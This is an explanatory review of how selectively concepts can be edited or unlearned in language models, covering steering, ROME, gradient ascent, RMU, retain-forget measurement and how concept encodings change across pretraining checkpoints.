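# Whether learned concepts become more selectively editable as training proceeds

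## What makes an edit to a language model selective, and how is that measured?

Concept editing changes a trained language model so that it loses or alters what it has learned about one subject and keeps everything else. Developers may want this because a model that can tutor a biology student may also be able to help someone cultivate a pathogen. A model may also have memorised a private person's details or hold an outdated fact. Training a new model without the unwanted material would solve most of these problems, but that costs about as much as the first training did, so researchers look for cheaper ways to change the existing model.

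An edit to a language model is selective if it does little damage to knowledge it wasn't meant to change. Removing knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, tends to remove some ordinary virology too, and sometimes a little of everything else the model knows. A few research groups have begun to ask whether selectivity depends on how long the model has trained. Longer training may separate subjects more, which would make any one of them easier to remove, but it could also tie them together more tightly.

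### Parameters, activations and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. For example, given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), a good model gives "Seattle" the highest probability.

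Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a language model behaves, and they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from a particular text to make its prediction. It computes them in a stack of layers, each of which reads a list of numbers for every token, adds its own contribution and passes the sum to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation that passes between layers. An edit can change the parameters, which alters the model permanently, or the activations, which affects the model only while the edit is being applied.

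Loss measures how badly the model predicts a test text. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The loss on the text is the average over its tokens.

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of text, uses the gradient to work out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained small models of 254 million parameters for 9,689 steps on roughly 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A checkpoint is a copy of all the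 parameters at one point in training. Researchers who keep checkpoints can later edit the model as it was at, say, 10% or 60% of training.

### Four kinds of edit

Activation steering changes a model's activations without changing its parameters. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in a chosen property and average the differences in activations to get a direction v in activation space. When they later use the model, they replace each activation x at a chosen layer with x + αv, where a positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied this method to behaviours such as flattery and refusal. Steering along one direction often changes other behaviours unintentionally, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict these side effects.

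Weight rewriting targets a single fact. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table in which a subject is the key and its properties are the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix so that the key yields the new value, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. The edited model should give the new answer, including when the question is paraphrased, and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

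Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on forget data, meaning text about the concept to be removed. Used alone, it quickly reduced the whole model's usefulness to zero in the experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), until the model produced gibberish. Researchers therefore add a second term that keeps the loss low on retain data, meaning text about everything the model should keep. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the total as a forget term plus α times a retain term, where a larger α protects the retain data more strongly.

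Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) also changes the parameters, but its training objective is defined on the model's internal activations. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a form that pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector, so that later layers effectively receive noise when the forbidden subject comes up, and keeps activations on retain text close to those of the original model. An early version in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used a more meaningful target. It pushed activations on hazardous text in the direction given by the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and for "You are an expert at" it.

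Gradient ascent and RMU are forms of unlearning, which is further training of a finished model to remove or suppress chosen knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that the word covers. One is to cancel the influence of particular documents, as when a person asks a company to delete their data. The other is to remove a whole concept, of which the available documents are only samples. The natural standard for removing a concept is a model that never trained on any example of it. Such a model would still predict some virology text correctly, because general English and biology are enough to predict part of it. Complete removal therefore means raising the edited model's loss on the concept to the loss of that never-trained model, and no further. Wybitul and colleagues stop their edits slightly above that level,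 on the grounds that any further rise reflects damage to the model.

### Retain cost at matched forgetting

Each of these edits has a strength setting, which is the multiple α in steering and the learning rate or number of steps in unlearning. A stronger edit usually causes more forgetting and more damage, so the damage is hard to interpret without knowing how much was forgotten. Selectivity is therefore compared at matched forgetting, when two edits, or two models, have reached the same rise in loss on forget data. The edit with the smaller rise in loss on retain data is more selective.

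Researchers run the edit at many settings and plot how much the model forgets against how much the edit damages what it should retain. They discard any setting if another forgets as much with less damage. The remaining points form the retain-forget frontier, which shows the least damage achieved at each level of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues built theirs from four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared models where forget loss had risen by 0.4. They measured the rises in forget and retain loss relative to each model's losses before the edit, because these differed between models.

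Comparing editing methods at only one setting can be badly misleading. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods, RMU and KL Min, on a model that handles images and text. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Many badly tuned settings made the model forget the material it was meant to retain as much as the target, so those edits were not selective. The paper also found that models could appear to forget the pictures used in the edit while still recognising other pictures of the same thing, so tests have to use new texts or images.

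Some researchers instead hold the damage fixed and compare how well the edits work. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) first brings every edited model back to about the same performance on retained data and then compares how much each has forgotten. Raj does something similar for steering, limiting the loss of accuracy on general tests to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. When Raj retested the chosen settings on new questions, only 37.5% of those chosen under the 1-point limit kept their effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. Good edits do little damage, and such small losses are hard to measure reliably.

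The choice of retain data matters at least as much. Wybitul and colleagues removed biology, about 3.7% of their training text, and set aside medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent data, the kept subjects closest to biology. Adjacent subjects are the hardest test because they share vocabulary, facts and presumably internal structure with the target, so more of the damage spills over onto them. The unlearning methods also train only on forget and retain text, so they do nothing to protect the adjacent subjects.

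In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the early version of RMU cut one model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score held up. But its scores in introductory virology and computer security fell steeply, which the MMLU average barely reflected. *RA²* (2026) also found that some edited models stay close to the original on MMLU but fall more sharply on questions near the removed subject. *RA²* attributes this to harmless questions activating features close to those of the removed subject, because the edit has moved those activations to a region that later layers cannot use.

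### A worked example

The measure behaves oddly when the two models are an early and a late checkpoint of the same run. Suppose a researcher tries to remove virology by applying gradient ascent with identical settings to a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining and to the final checkpoint. She then repeats the edit on the final checkpoint at a much lower strength. The numbers in the table are invented.

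| Invented losses | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint, same settings | Late checkpoint, weaker edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget loss before the edit | 3.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Forget loss after the edit | 3.60 | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| Rise in forget loss | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Retain loss before the edit | 3.10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Retain loss after the edit | 3.14 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Retain cost | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
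| Forget loss of a model of the same age that never saw virology | 3.60 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

Neither the final forget loss nor the retain loss is enough on its own to show which edit was more selective. The early checkpoint ends with a higher forget loss than the late one, 3.60 against 3.20, but it was already bad at virology before the edit, with a forget loss only 0.20 below that of a model that had never seen the subject. The early edit also raised the retain loss by less, 0.04 against 0.12, but it removed only a quarter as much.

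The result reverses when both checkpoints are compared at the same amount of forgetting. At a rise of 0.20, the damage is 0.01 for the late checkpoint and 0.04 for the early one, so the late checkpoint is four times as selective. Dividing damage by forgetting misses most of this gap, giving 0.20 for the early checkpoint and 0.15 for the late one under the stronger edit. That ratio is a fair comparison only if damage grows in proportion to forgetting, and damage may well grow faster. Chew and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the model, that forgetting an amount γ does at least μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K of damage to retention, where K, μ and ε₀ are constants from those assumptions and the leading term grows with the square of γ.

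There is a complication, and it seems to me under-appreciated.

A rise of 0.20 removes everything the early checkpoint had learned about virology but only a quarter of what the late one had learned. Complete removal does less collateral damage to the early checkpoint after all, at 0.04 compared with 0.12 for the late one. Comparing edits at matched forgetting measures their precision, but the damage from complete removal also depends on how much there is to remove.

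Measurements on the retain set have the same defect. Suppose the early checkpoint has a loss of 3.50 on cell biology, and a model that never saw cell biology would have 3.60. An edit that removed all of the early checkpoint's cell biology would raise its loss by only 0.10, which looks mild. The late checkpoint has learned far more cell biology, so its loss could rise by more even if the edit removed a smaller share. Real models do start out having learned this little. When Krishnan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, accuracy on new questions about those people climbed steadily through training and levelled off at around 80%. A fair comparison across checkpoints therefore reports how much each one had learned about the target and its neighbours before the edit.

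### Localisation, entanglement and tamper resistance

Localisation is the degree to which a small, identifiable set of parameters, neurons or directions carries a concept. Meng and colleagues looked for it by running a model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, such as "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal activation to its original value, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

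Entanglement is the degree to which two subjects share internal structure. A localised concept can still be entangled, for example if the few neurons that carry virology also carry immunology. A concept can also be spread across the whole network and share little structure with anything else. Entanglement affects selectivity more directly than localisation does, because an edit to shared structure changes both subjects. Wybitul and colleagues found that, under two of three unlearning methods, their least entangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on the knowledge meant to be retained as their most entangled model did.

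Tamper resistance is a separate property that describes how much further training an outsider needs to bring the removed knowledge back. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the edited model (training it further on a narrow body of text) on the removed subject and counting the tokens it takes to return to the loss of an unedited model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), it took 13 million tokens to undo RMU and 92 million to undo a method that confines a subject to designated parameters during pretraining and then deletes those parameters.

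Further training can undo even a selective edit. RMU does very little damage to retained knowledge, but *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that an early version of RMU did not prevent relearning in open models. High loss on the forgotten material doesn't guarantee that an edit will last either. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested suppression during pretraining, which interleaves ordinary training with steps that push the model away from a subject. One variant ended pretraining with much higher loss on medical text than another, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

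### Three questions about timing

Claims that concepts become easier or harder to edit "with training" can refer to three different experiments.

To test whether later checkpoints are easier to edit precisely than earlier ones, a researcher can take frozen copies from a single training run, apply the same kind of edit to each, and compare the frontiers, with no training after the edit. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) compares successive checkpoints this way for steering and reports that steering starts to work late in training. That finding concerns whether an edit takes effect, so it leaves open what else the edit damages.

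The best time to start an intervention during pretraining depends on both the state of the model at that point and the training that follows. Ordinary pretraining may repair the damage to retained subjects, or it may teach the unwanted subject again. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens and found no single best time. A late start also leaves less training in which to intervene, unless the researcher fits the same number of steps into a shorter stretch, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

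Longer training may make knowledge harder to remove, meaning that an edit must be stronger. The required strength often depends on how many times a fact appeared in training, which can differ widely between two facts in the same checkpoint. Later checkpoints could need stronger edits and still be easier to edit precisely. For example, removing a well-learned subject might take ten times as many steps of gradient ascent and still leave the model's other knowledge intact.

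Early in pretraining, a model has learned rather general features, and it may use much the same ones to predict a medical article as to predict any formal scientific prose. Gradient ascent on medical text would then damage its predictions on all scientific prose. Medical knowledge could be removed separately only after the model had learned what is specific to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this as one possible explanation of their results on start times, but they did not examine the model's internal features to check it.

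The opposing intuition is that repetition ties a fact to more and more other facts, so that by the end of training the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France supports predictions about French politics, railways and novels. Krishnan and colleagues expected frequent facts to resist removal because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. Chew and colleagues suggest that knowledge from long pretraining may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge, whereas facts added by brief fine-tuning are more separate.

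As a model trains, broad fields such as medicine might separate from one another while individual facts within them gain connections. Editing a whole field would then be more selective late in training than early, while editing a single fact would be less selective.

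## How does the way a model encodes a concept change during pretraining?

How precisely an edit can target a concept such as virology depends on how the model encodes that concept at the time of the edit. To study how the encoding changes, researchers run saved checkpoints on the same texts and compare their internal activity. Some track directions in activation space, while others track components such as neurons, attention heads and, in some designs, larger blocks called experts. Most report that internal structure becomes more specialised at some point in training, but they define specialisation differently, and few of these definitions help predict how much damage an edit would do.

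### Tracking a feature across checkpoints

A single number in an activation seldom corresponds to a single concept, so many researchers treat the activation as a sum of directions, each with its own meaning and only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions, usually called features, from a large sample of activations. Researchers can then guess what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

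Comparing checkpoints this way is awkward because an autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint and another trained on the final one learn separate dictionaries of features, and a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) point out in *TopK Language Models* that even autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features when they start from different random seeds.

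Crosscoders get round the problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. A crosscoder takes the activations that each checkpoint produces on the same token and computes one strength fᵢ for each feature i. From these shared strengths it rebuilds the activation xₜ of every checkpoint t:

xₜ ≈ bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₜ

Here bₜ is a constant and dᵢₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. By construction, feature i is the same feature at every checkpoint, but its direction can change in angle and length. A length near zero means that the feature hardly exists yet, so the checkpoint where the length starts to grow marks when the feature appears.

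*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applied crosscoders to snapshots of pretraining and found two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how often tokens and short sequences occur. Most features begin to form around a specific point, and more complex patterns emerge later, in the feature learning phase. The paper also traced causal links between how features evolve and how well the model performs. On this account, there would be little to edit in a concept's features before the point at which most features begin to form.

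*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, after 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Replacing the real activations with ones rebuilt from a shared dictionary of features mostly raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training, so the dictionary captured most of what each checkpoint was doing. Early features tended to detect particular pieces of words. One responded to "-ans", as in "vans", and its relative effect on the model's output was 0.53 after 1 billion tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. Later features detected whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

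An abstract feature is more useful to an editor than a detector for "-ans", but the model may also use it for more purposes. A feature for nouns formed from verbs presumably helps the model with medical text, legal text and much else, so removing it could make the model worse at all of them.

### How much of an activation the model needs

A feature can be present in a model's activations without affecting its predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect by deleting parts of the activations and measuring how much the predictions changed. They used seven models: three small Pythia models, OLMo-1B, two sizes of EuroBERT, and ModernCamemBERT. The EuroBERT and ModernCamemBERT models learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers examined eight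 checkpoints and six layers of each model.

At every checkpoint and layer, they collected the output of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. They used four standard mathematical methods, one at a time, to split this output into candidate coordinates, between 257 and 1,025 of them depending on the model. Each coordinate i then got a gate zᵢ between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and they adjusted the gates to make the following sum small:

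L + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

L measures the error caused by replacing the real activation with the gated one. The constant λ, set to 0.001, controls the penalty for each coordinate kept. Finally, the gated activation was inserted into the model and its effect was measured on 3,000 new texts.

The share of candidates that the gates kept depended heavily on the choice of L. When L measured how badly the gated version reproduced the activation itself, the gates kept a median of 73.0% of the candidates. When L measured how far the model's predictions moved, they kept 6.6%. Accuracy fell by 0.80 percentage points with the smaller selection and 0.37 with the larger one, and both moved the predictions very little. But the activation rebuilt from 6.6% of the coordinates was a poor match for the original, with a squared error 96% as large as the error from using the average activation for every text. Most of the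 variation in the activations therefore seems to lie in directions that the later layers hardly use.

The 6.6% figure is limited evidence about any particular concept, because Bernas and colleagues did not look for one. The figure describes everything a block contributes to predicting one token in each of a mixed set of web and encyclopedia texts. It also varied from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in Pythia-70M. In 31.2% of the ModernCamemBERT cases, no gate stayed above one half, although the typical effect on that model's predictions was tiny. A small selection may sometimes mean only that the model does not need that block.

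Bernas and colleagues compared the shift in predictions across checkpoints using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In the Pythia models, the shift rose almost without interruption through training, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 between checkpoint order and the size of the shift. It also rose in OLMo-1B and ModernCamemBERT, fell in EuroBERT-210M and was mixed in EuroBERT-610M. The table gives the results for the gates chosen to preserve predictions.

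| Model | Median share of coordinates kept | Prediction shift at last checkpoint, as a multiple of the first | Change in share kept, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 46.6% | 2.5 | +32 |
| Pythia-160M | 22.9% | 2.7 | +25 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.1% | 2.0 | +28 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.6% | 2.2 | +1 |
| EuroBERT-210M | 6.6% | 0.16 | −3 |
| EuroBERT-610M | 2.7% | 0.5 | 0 |
| ModernCamemBERT | 0.8% | 2.2 | +2 |

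An encoding becomes more compact if fewer coordinates do the same job equally well. Showing this would require comparing coordinate counts at a fixed prediction shift, or shifts at a fixed count. Bernas and colleagues instead held the penalty λ constant, so both the count and the shift could change. The Pythia models kept more coordinates and preserved the predictions less well, which is hard to reconcile with growing compactness. OLMo-1B and ModernCamemBERT kept about the same share of coordinates while the shift doubled. EuroBERT-210M provides the clearest evidence of growing compactness.

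A rising shift doesn't prove that concepts spread out, either. Early in training, a model's predictions depend little on context, so almost any selection of coordinates preserves them. A trained model's predictions are harder to preserve. Bernas and colleagues also restarted the gates at each checkpoint and didn't record which coordinates survived from one to the next, so the trend could hide some concepts that became more compact and others that spread. They had only one training run per model.

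The raw activations became more concentrated. With singular value decomposition, one of the four methods, fewer coordinates carried most of the activation's energy at the last checkpoint than at the first in 36 of 42 model-layer combinations. From the geometry of the activations alone, the models would have appeared to be getting more compact, even though the part the Pythia models needed for their predictions was growing.

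### A harmfulness probe that works before training

Other researchers start from a concept they can name. One group followed harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots from step 0 onwards. They used 1,000 prompts from each of seven categories, including violence, drug abuse, hate speech and privacy violation. For each category, they computed a steering direction from harmful and harmless prompts, always at the same middle layer. The direction can also serve as a probe, which scores a new prompt as more harmful the further its activation lies along the direction.

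The probe's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The score was already very high near initialisation, when the network had learned almost nothing. Even random parameters turn different words into different activations, so a probe can separate two sets of prompts by their vocabulary even if the network does not represent harm.

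Rewording the test prompts lowered some early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, though scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network. A stricter test compared harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. On this test, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the score rose more or less steadily with training. Paraphrasing the harmless versions raised the early scores again, apparently because the probe could now detect differences in phrasing. A high probe score at an early checkpoint therefore means little without an untrained network's score for comparison, and a good score from an untrained network means the test is faulty.

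The angles between the seven directions are more informative for editing. Each category's similarity to a general direction for harm changed sharply in the first few thousand steps and then stayed roughly level for the rest of pretraining. Most of the change in the angles between categories happened before step 100,000 of a main training stage that ran past 900,000. Violence, financial crime, drug offences and other non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster, and privacy stayed the furthest from the rest. The directions kept turning after step 100,000, but they turned together, along with the activations for harmless prompts, so the angles between them changed little.

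There is no sign here that the directions for violence and drug offences move apart with more pretraining. If they are as close at the end as in the middle, pushing the model along one will also push it along the other. But part of this layout was already visible at step 0, where vocabulary presumably accounts for some of it, as it does for the scores. Directions from the earliest checkpoints also failed to steer the finished model reliably.

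### Attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) followed all 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks of OLMo-7B as the model learned simple facts. They chose 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital, a company's headquarters or a film's director, and ran sentences like "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" through 40 training snapshots and the finished model. They traced each predicted token back through the network, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold.

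They then sorted the heads by the tokens each contributed to. A general head contributed to more than 10% of all tokens on average. A relation-answer head exceeded 10% only on the answers for a particular relation, such as capitals, and an answer-specific head did so only on the answer to a single fact.

The number of active heads rose from 113 (11% of all heads) in the first snapshot, taken after 20 billion tokens, to 423 (41%) in the finished model. General heads increased from 94 to 233, but their share of the active heads fell from 83% to 55%. Relation-answer heads rose from 8 to 78 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Hakimi and colleagues describe the model as depending first on broad components and specialising later.

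The set of specialised heads changed during pretraining. Hakimi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both divided by the number in either. For answer-specific heads, the overlap between the finished model and the previous snapshot was 0.2, although training had gone from 838 billion to about 2,700 billion tokens in between, which left ample time for change. Specialised heads also tended to become general ones, and their number grew only because new specialised heads appeared faster than old ones were lost. An editor who found the heads for a fact at one checkpoint could not rely on the same heads at the next.

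Feed-forward blocks mostly kept general roles. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact, because each block contains many neurons that could specialise individually and their study used a much higher threshold for these blocks.

The "answer-specific" category is also based only on a test of 160 short sentences. A head qualifies if it contributes to "Ottawa" and to little else in that test, but it may contribute to many things outside the test, and deleting it could affect any of them.

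### Neurons in a sparse model

Takahashi and colleagues made neurons easier to follow by using TopK models, which keep only the 64 largest activations in each layer except the last two and set the rest to zero. Each neuron keeps the same position in the activation vector at every layer and checkpoint, so they could follow a single neuron throughout training without fitting a dictionary afterwards.

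They measured how specialised a neuron was by its token entropy. If p_d is the share of a neuron's average activation that falls on token d of the vocabulary, the entropy is

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d

A neuron's entropy is 0 if it responds to one word and highest if it responds equally to all 32,000 tokens. Its semantic entropy is low when the tokens that activate it strongly are related in meaning. In the sparse layers, the lower end of the range fell on both measures during training, so the most selective neurons became more selective. Neuron 894 came to respond to the word "work", only in the lower layers up to about step 1,000 and later in nearly all layers.

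It's unclear whether this carries over to ordinary models. Takahashi and colleagues introduced the sparsity gradually over the first fifth of training, so the tightening constraint may have caused some of the early specialisation. They compared sparse and ordinary models only at the end of training, when the sparse ones had much lower entropy. The sparse models were also weaker at some tasks. On the easy questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, the largest sparse model got 32.6% right, and an ordinary model of the same depth and width got 64.1%.

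### Circuits for newly learned concepts

A circuit is a small subset of a network's connections that can do a given task almost as well as the whole model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied circuits for individual concepts as they formed. Because a finished model already knows real concepts, they gave invented names to 1,000 of them, such as "dog", and trained finished models further on facts about them. The circuit for a concept was a set of the most important connections that together preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on its facts.

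The circuits became denser as the models learned, meaning they used more of the possible connections among their parts. Density rose sharply for about one and a half passes through the training text, then slowly until it levelled off after about five. When Yao and colleagues later trained the models on unrelated biographies, density rose briefly, then declined and settled while the models forgot the invented concepts.

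Concepts that the models learned more strongly also tended to be forgotten more. This suggests that a well-established concept can be rather fragile, which would matter for editing, but some of the correlation must come from how Yao and colleagues defined the two measures. Learning was the rise in the right answer's score during the first stage of training, and forgetting was the fall in that score during the second. A concept that happens to have a high score at the end of the first stage will therefore look both well learned and badly forgotten. In a separate test on real facts, circuit density was useful for choosing which material to revisit. When GPT-2 Large kept revisiting 1% of its earlier material while it learned the biographies, its accuracy on the real facts was 22.5% if density determined the choice and 11.8% if the choice was random.

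The results on related concepts are more directly relevant to selectivity. Yao and colleagues trained each concept alongside 100 others that were closely, moderately or weakly related to it. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 0.575 when the other concepts were closely related, 0.672 when they were moderately related and 0.759 when they were weakly related. The order was the same in three larger models, and also when the concepts had no words in common. Closely related concepts also shared more of their circuits' connections, so they were more entangled.

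These results come from models that had already been pretrained and were then taught a few new, artificial concepts. A model in ordinary pretraining learns many concepts at once, so its circuits for a concept may form differently.

### Domain neurons that are distinct from the start

The strongest evidence against a slow separation of subjects comes from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, each with 1,024 neurons, and uses 8 of them for each token.

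Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron's contribution on texts from a given domain, such as medicine, mathematics, code or Chinese. The score combines how strongly the neuron activates, the router's weight on its expert and the size of the neuron's output. They took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer as that domain's set, then measured how much the sets overlapped between two samples of the same domain and between two different domains. Randomly chosen sets would overlap by about 6.25%.

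At the earliest OLMoE checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, the overlap was already 70.5% within a domain and 20.8% across domains. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining, which ran to about 5,000 billion tokens. In OpenMoE, a second model of this type, the gap also held steady, at 30 to 35 points between 200 billion and 1,100 billion tokens, although the domain-specific neurons became concentrated in fewer experts over that time.

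The neurons that encode a concept kept changing during pretraining. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer by their score and compared the rankings between OLMoE's pretraining checkpoints. The correlation was 0.939 for neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.337 for the first and last, so the change was gradual but added up. The neurons also changed where the router's behaviour barely did. They picked out 240 cases with stable routing and changing neurons, and the same pattern held on fresh text in 209 of them. The amount of separation stayed constant while different neurons came to provide it.

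Three features of the measurement limit what we can conclude about editing. The first checkpoint comes 0.4% of the way through pretraining, so the measurement would miss any gradual separation before then. Each domain's set of neurons has a fixed size, so the measurement can't show whether a domain comes to need fewer neurons. Finally, the domains are far apart, and separating virology from immunology would be a much harder test. Medicine and computer code differ in vocabulary and format as well as content, and Zhou and colleagues found that format alone makes a large difference, with the sets for free-text and multiple-choice versions of the same domain overlapping by only 35% on average.

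### From specialised structure to precise edits

These studies are easier to reconcile if broad and fine structure are considered separately. Broad structure appears early. Fields such as medicine and code have separate neurons after less than 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, and the categories of harm settle into their relative positions in the first part of Olmo 3's. Finer structure keeps changing for much longer, as attention heads take up individual facts and features shift from representing word pieces to representing categories. Takahashi and colleagues trained for 20 billion tokens in total, no more than OLMoE had processed by its first checkpoint, so the neuron specialisation they found doesn't contradict a gap that stays flat after that checkpoint.

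If fields do separate this early, the remaining 99% of training may separate them little further, at least when they are as different as these. Any later improvement in editing would then have to come from finer distinctions, such as between virology and the rest of biology, or from something other than separation. The evidence on finer distinctions is mixed. Hakimi and colleagues found more heads devoted to single facts, while Yao and colleagues found related concepts sharing connections and interfering with one another.

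None of this is evidence that edits become more precise. Decoding a concept with a probe shows only that the activations contain information about it, and those of the untrained Olmo 3 network already contained enough for a near-perfect score. Even where the information is genuine, the model may not use the direction that the probe found. In Bernas and colleagues' experiments, gates kept 83.4% of coordinates when the target was what a simple readout could extract, but 6.6% when it was the model's own predictions. Removing a readable direction could therefore leave the model's knowledge intact or remove something else that lies along that direction.

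Specialisation is more relevant to selective editing, because it concerns the parts that an editor might change. But specialised neurons can still be shared between domains. In the six finished models that Zhou and colleagues examined, only 28% to 40% of the neurons in a domain's set belonged to that domain alone. The rest were also among the most important for at least one other domain, so deleting a whole set would affect several domains at once. Deleting only the exclusive neurons would affect other domains less, but the remaining shared neurons might be enough to preserve much of the target domain.

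Takahashi and colleagues edited a few of their specialised neurons by adding a constant to one neuron while the model continued a story. Raising the neuron for "work" produced text about power plants and engines. Raising a neuron for numbers produced a string of number words with almost no grammar, including "Three from the five five: Five: fourteen", so editing even a specialised neuron can damage the model's ability to write a sentence. A sample of text can't show how much of that damage comes from the strength of the edit and how much from the neuron's other functions. Separating the two requires comparing how much other knowledge and ability is lost for the same amount of forgetting, either between checkpoints or between models that differ in how separately they store the subject.

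## Does an edit do less damage when a concept is stored apart from others?

Specialised structure helps an editor only if it reduces the damage that edits do to other knowledge. Some researchers have tested whether an edit spares other knowledge if it changes only the parameters that carry the target. The results of these localisation tests are mixed and often negative. Others have tested whether an edit does less harm if the target is less entangled, meaning that it shares little structure with everything else. Those results are more encouraging, but they come mainly from one experiment on small models with an unusual training procedure.

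### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME edits by causal tracing, in which they restored single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They traced each fact and also tried a ROME edit on it at nine different layers. An edit's rewrite score was the rise in the probability p of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

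rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing results were a poor guide to where an edit would work best. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

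ROME's high success rate explains part of this. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

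An edit can work in a different place from the one tracing identifies because every layer adds to the same running sum, and a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the others. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When the unedited model was asked where Elon Musk was born, "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" already led at layer 24. The edit seems to have let the model reach an answer in fewer layers, and the old association may still be there.

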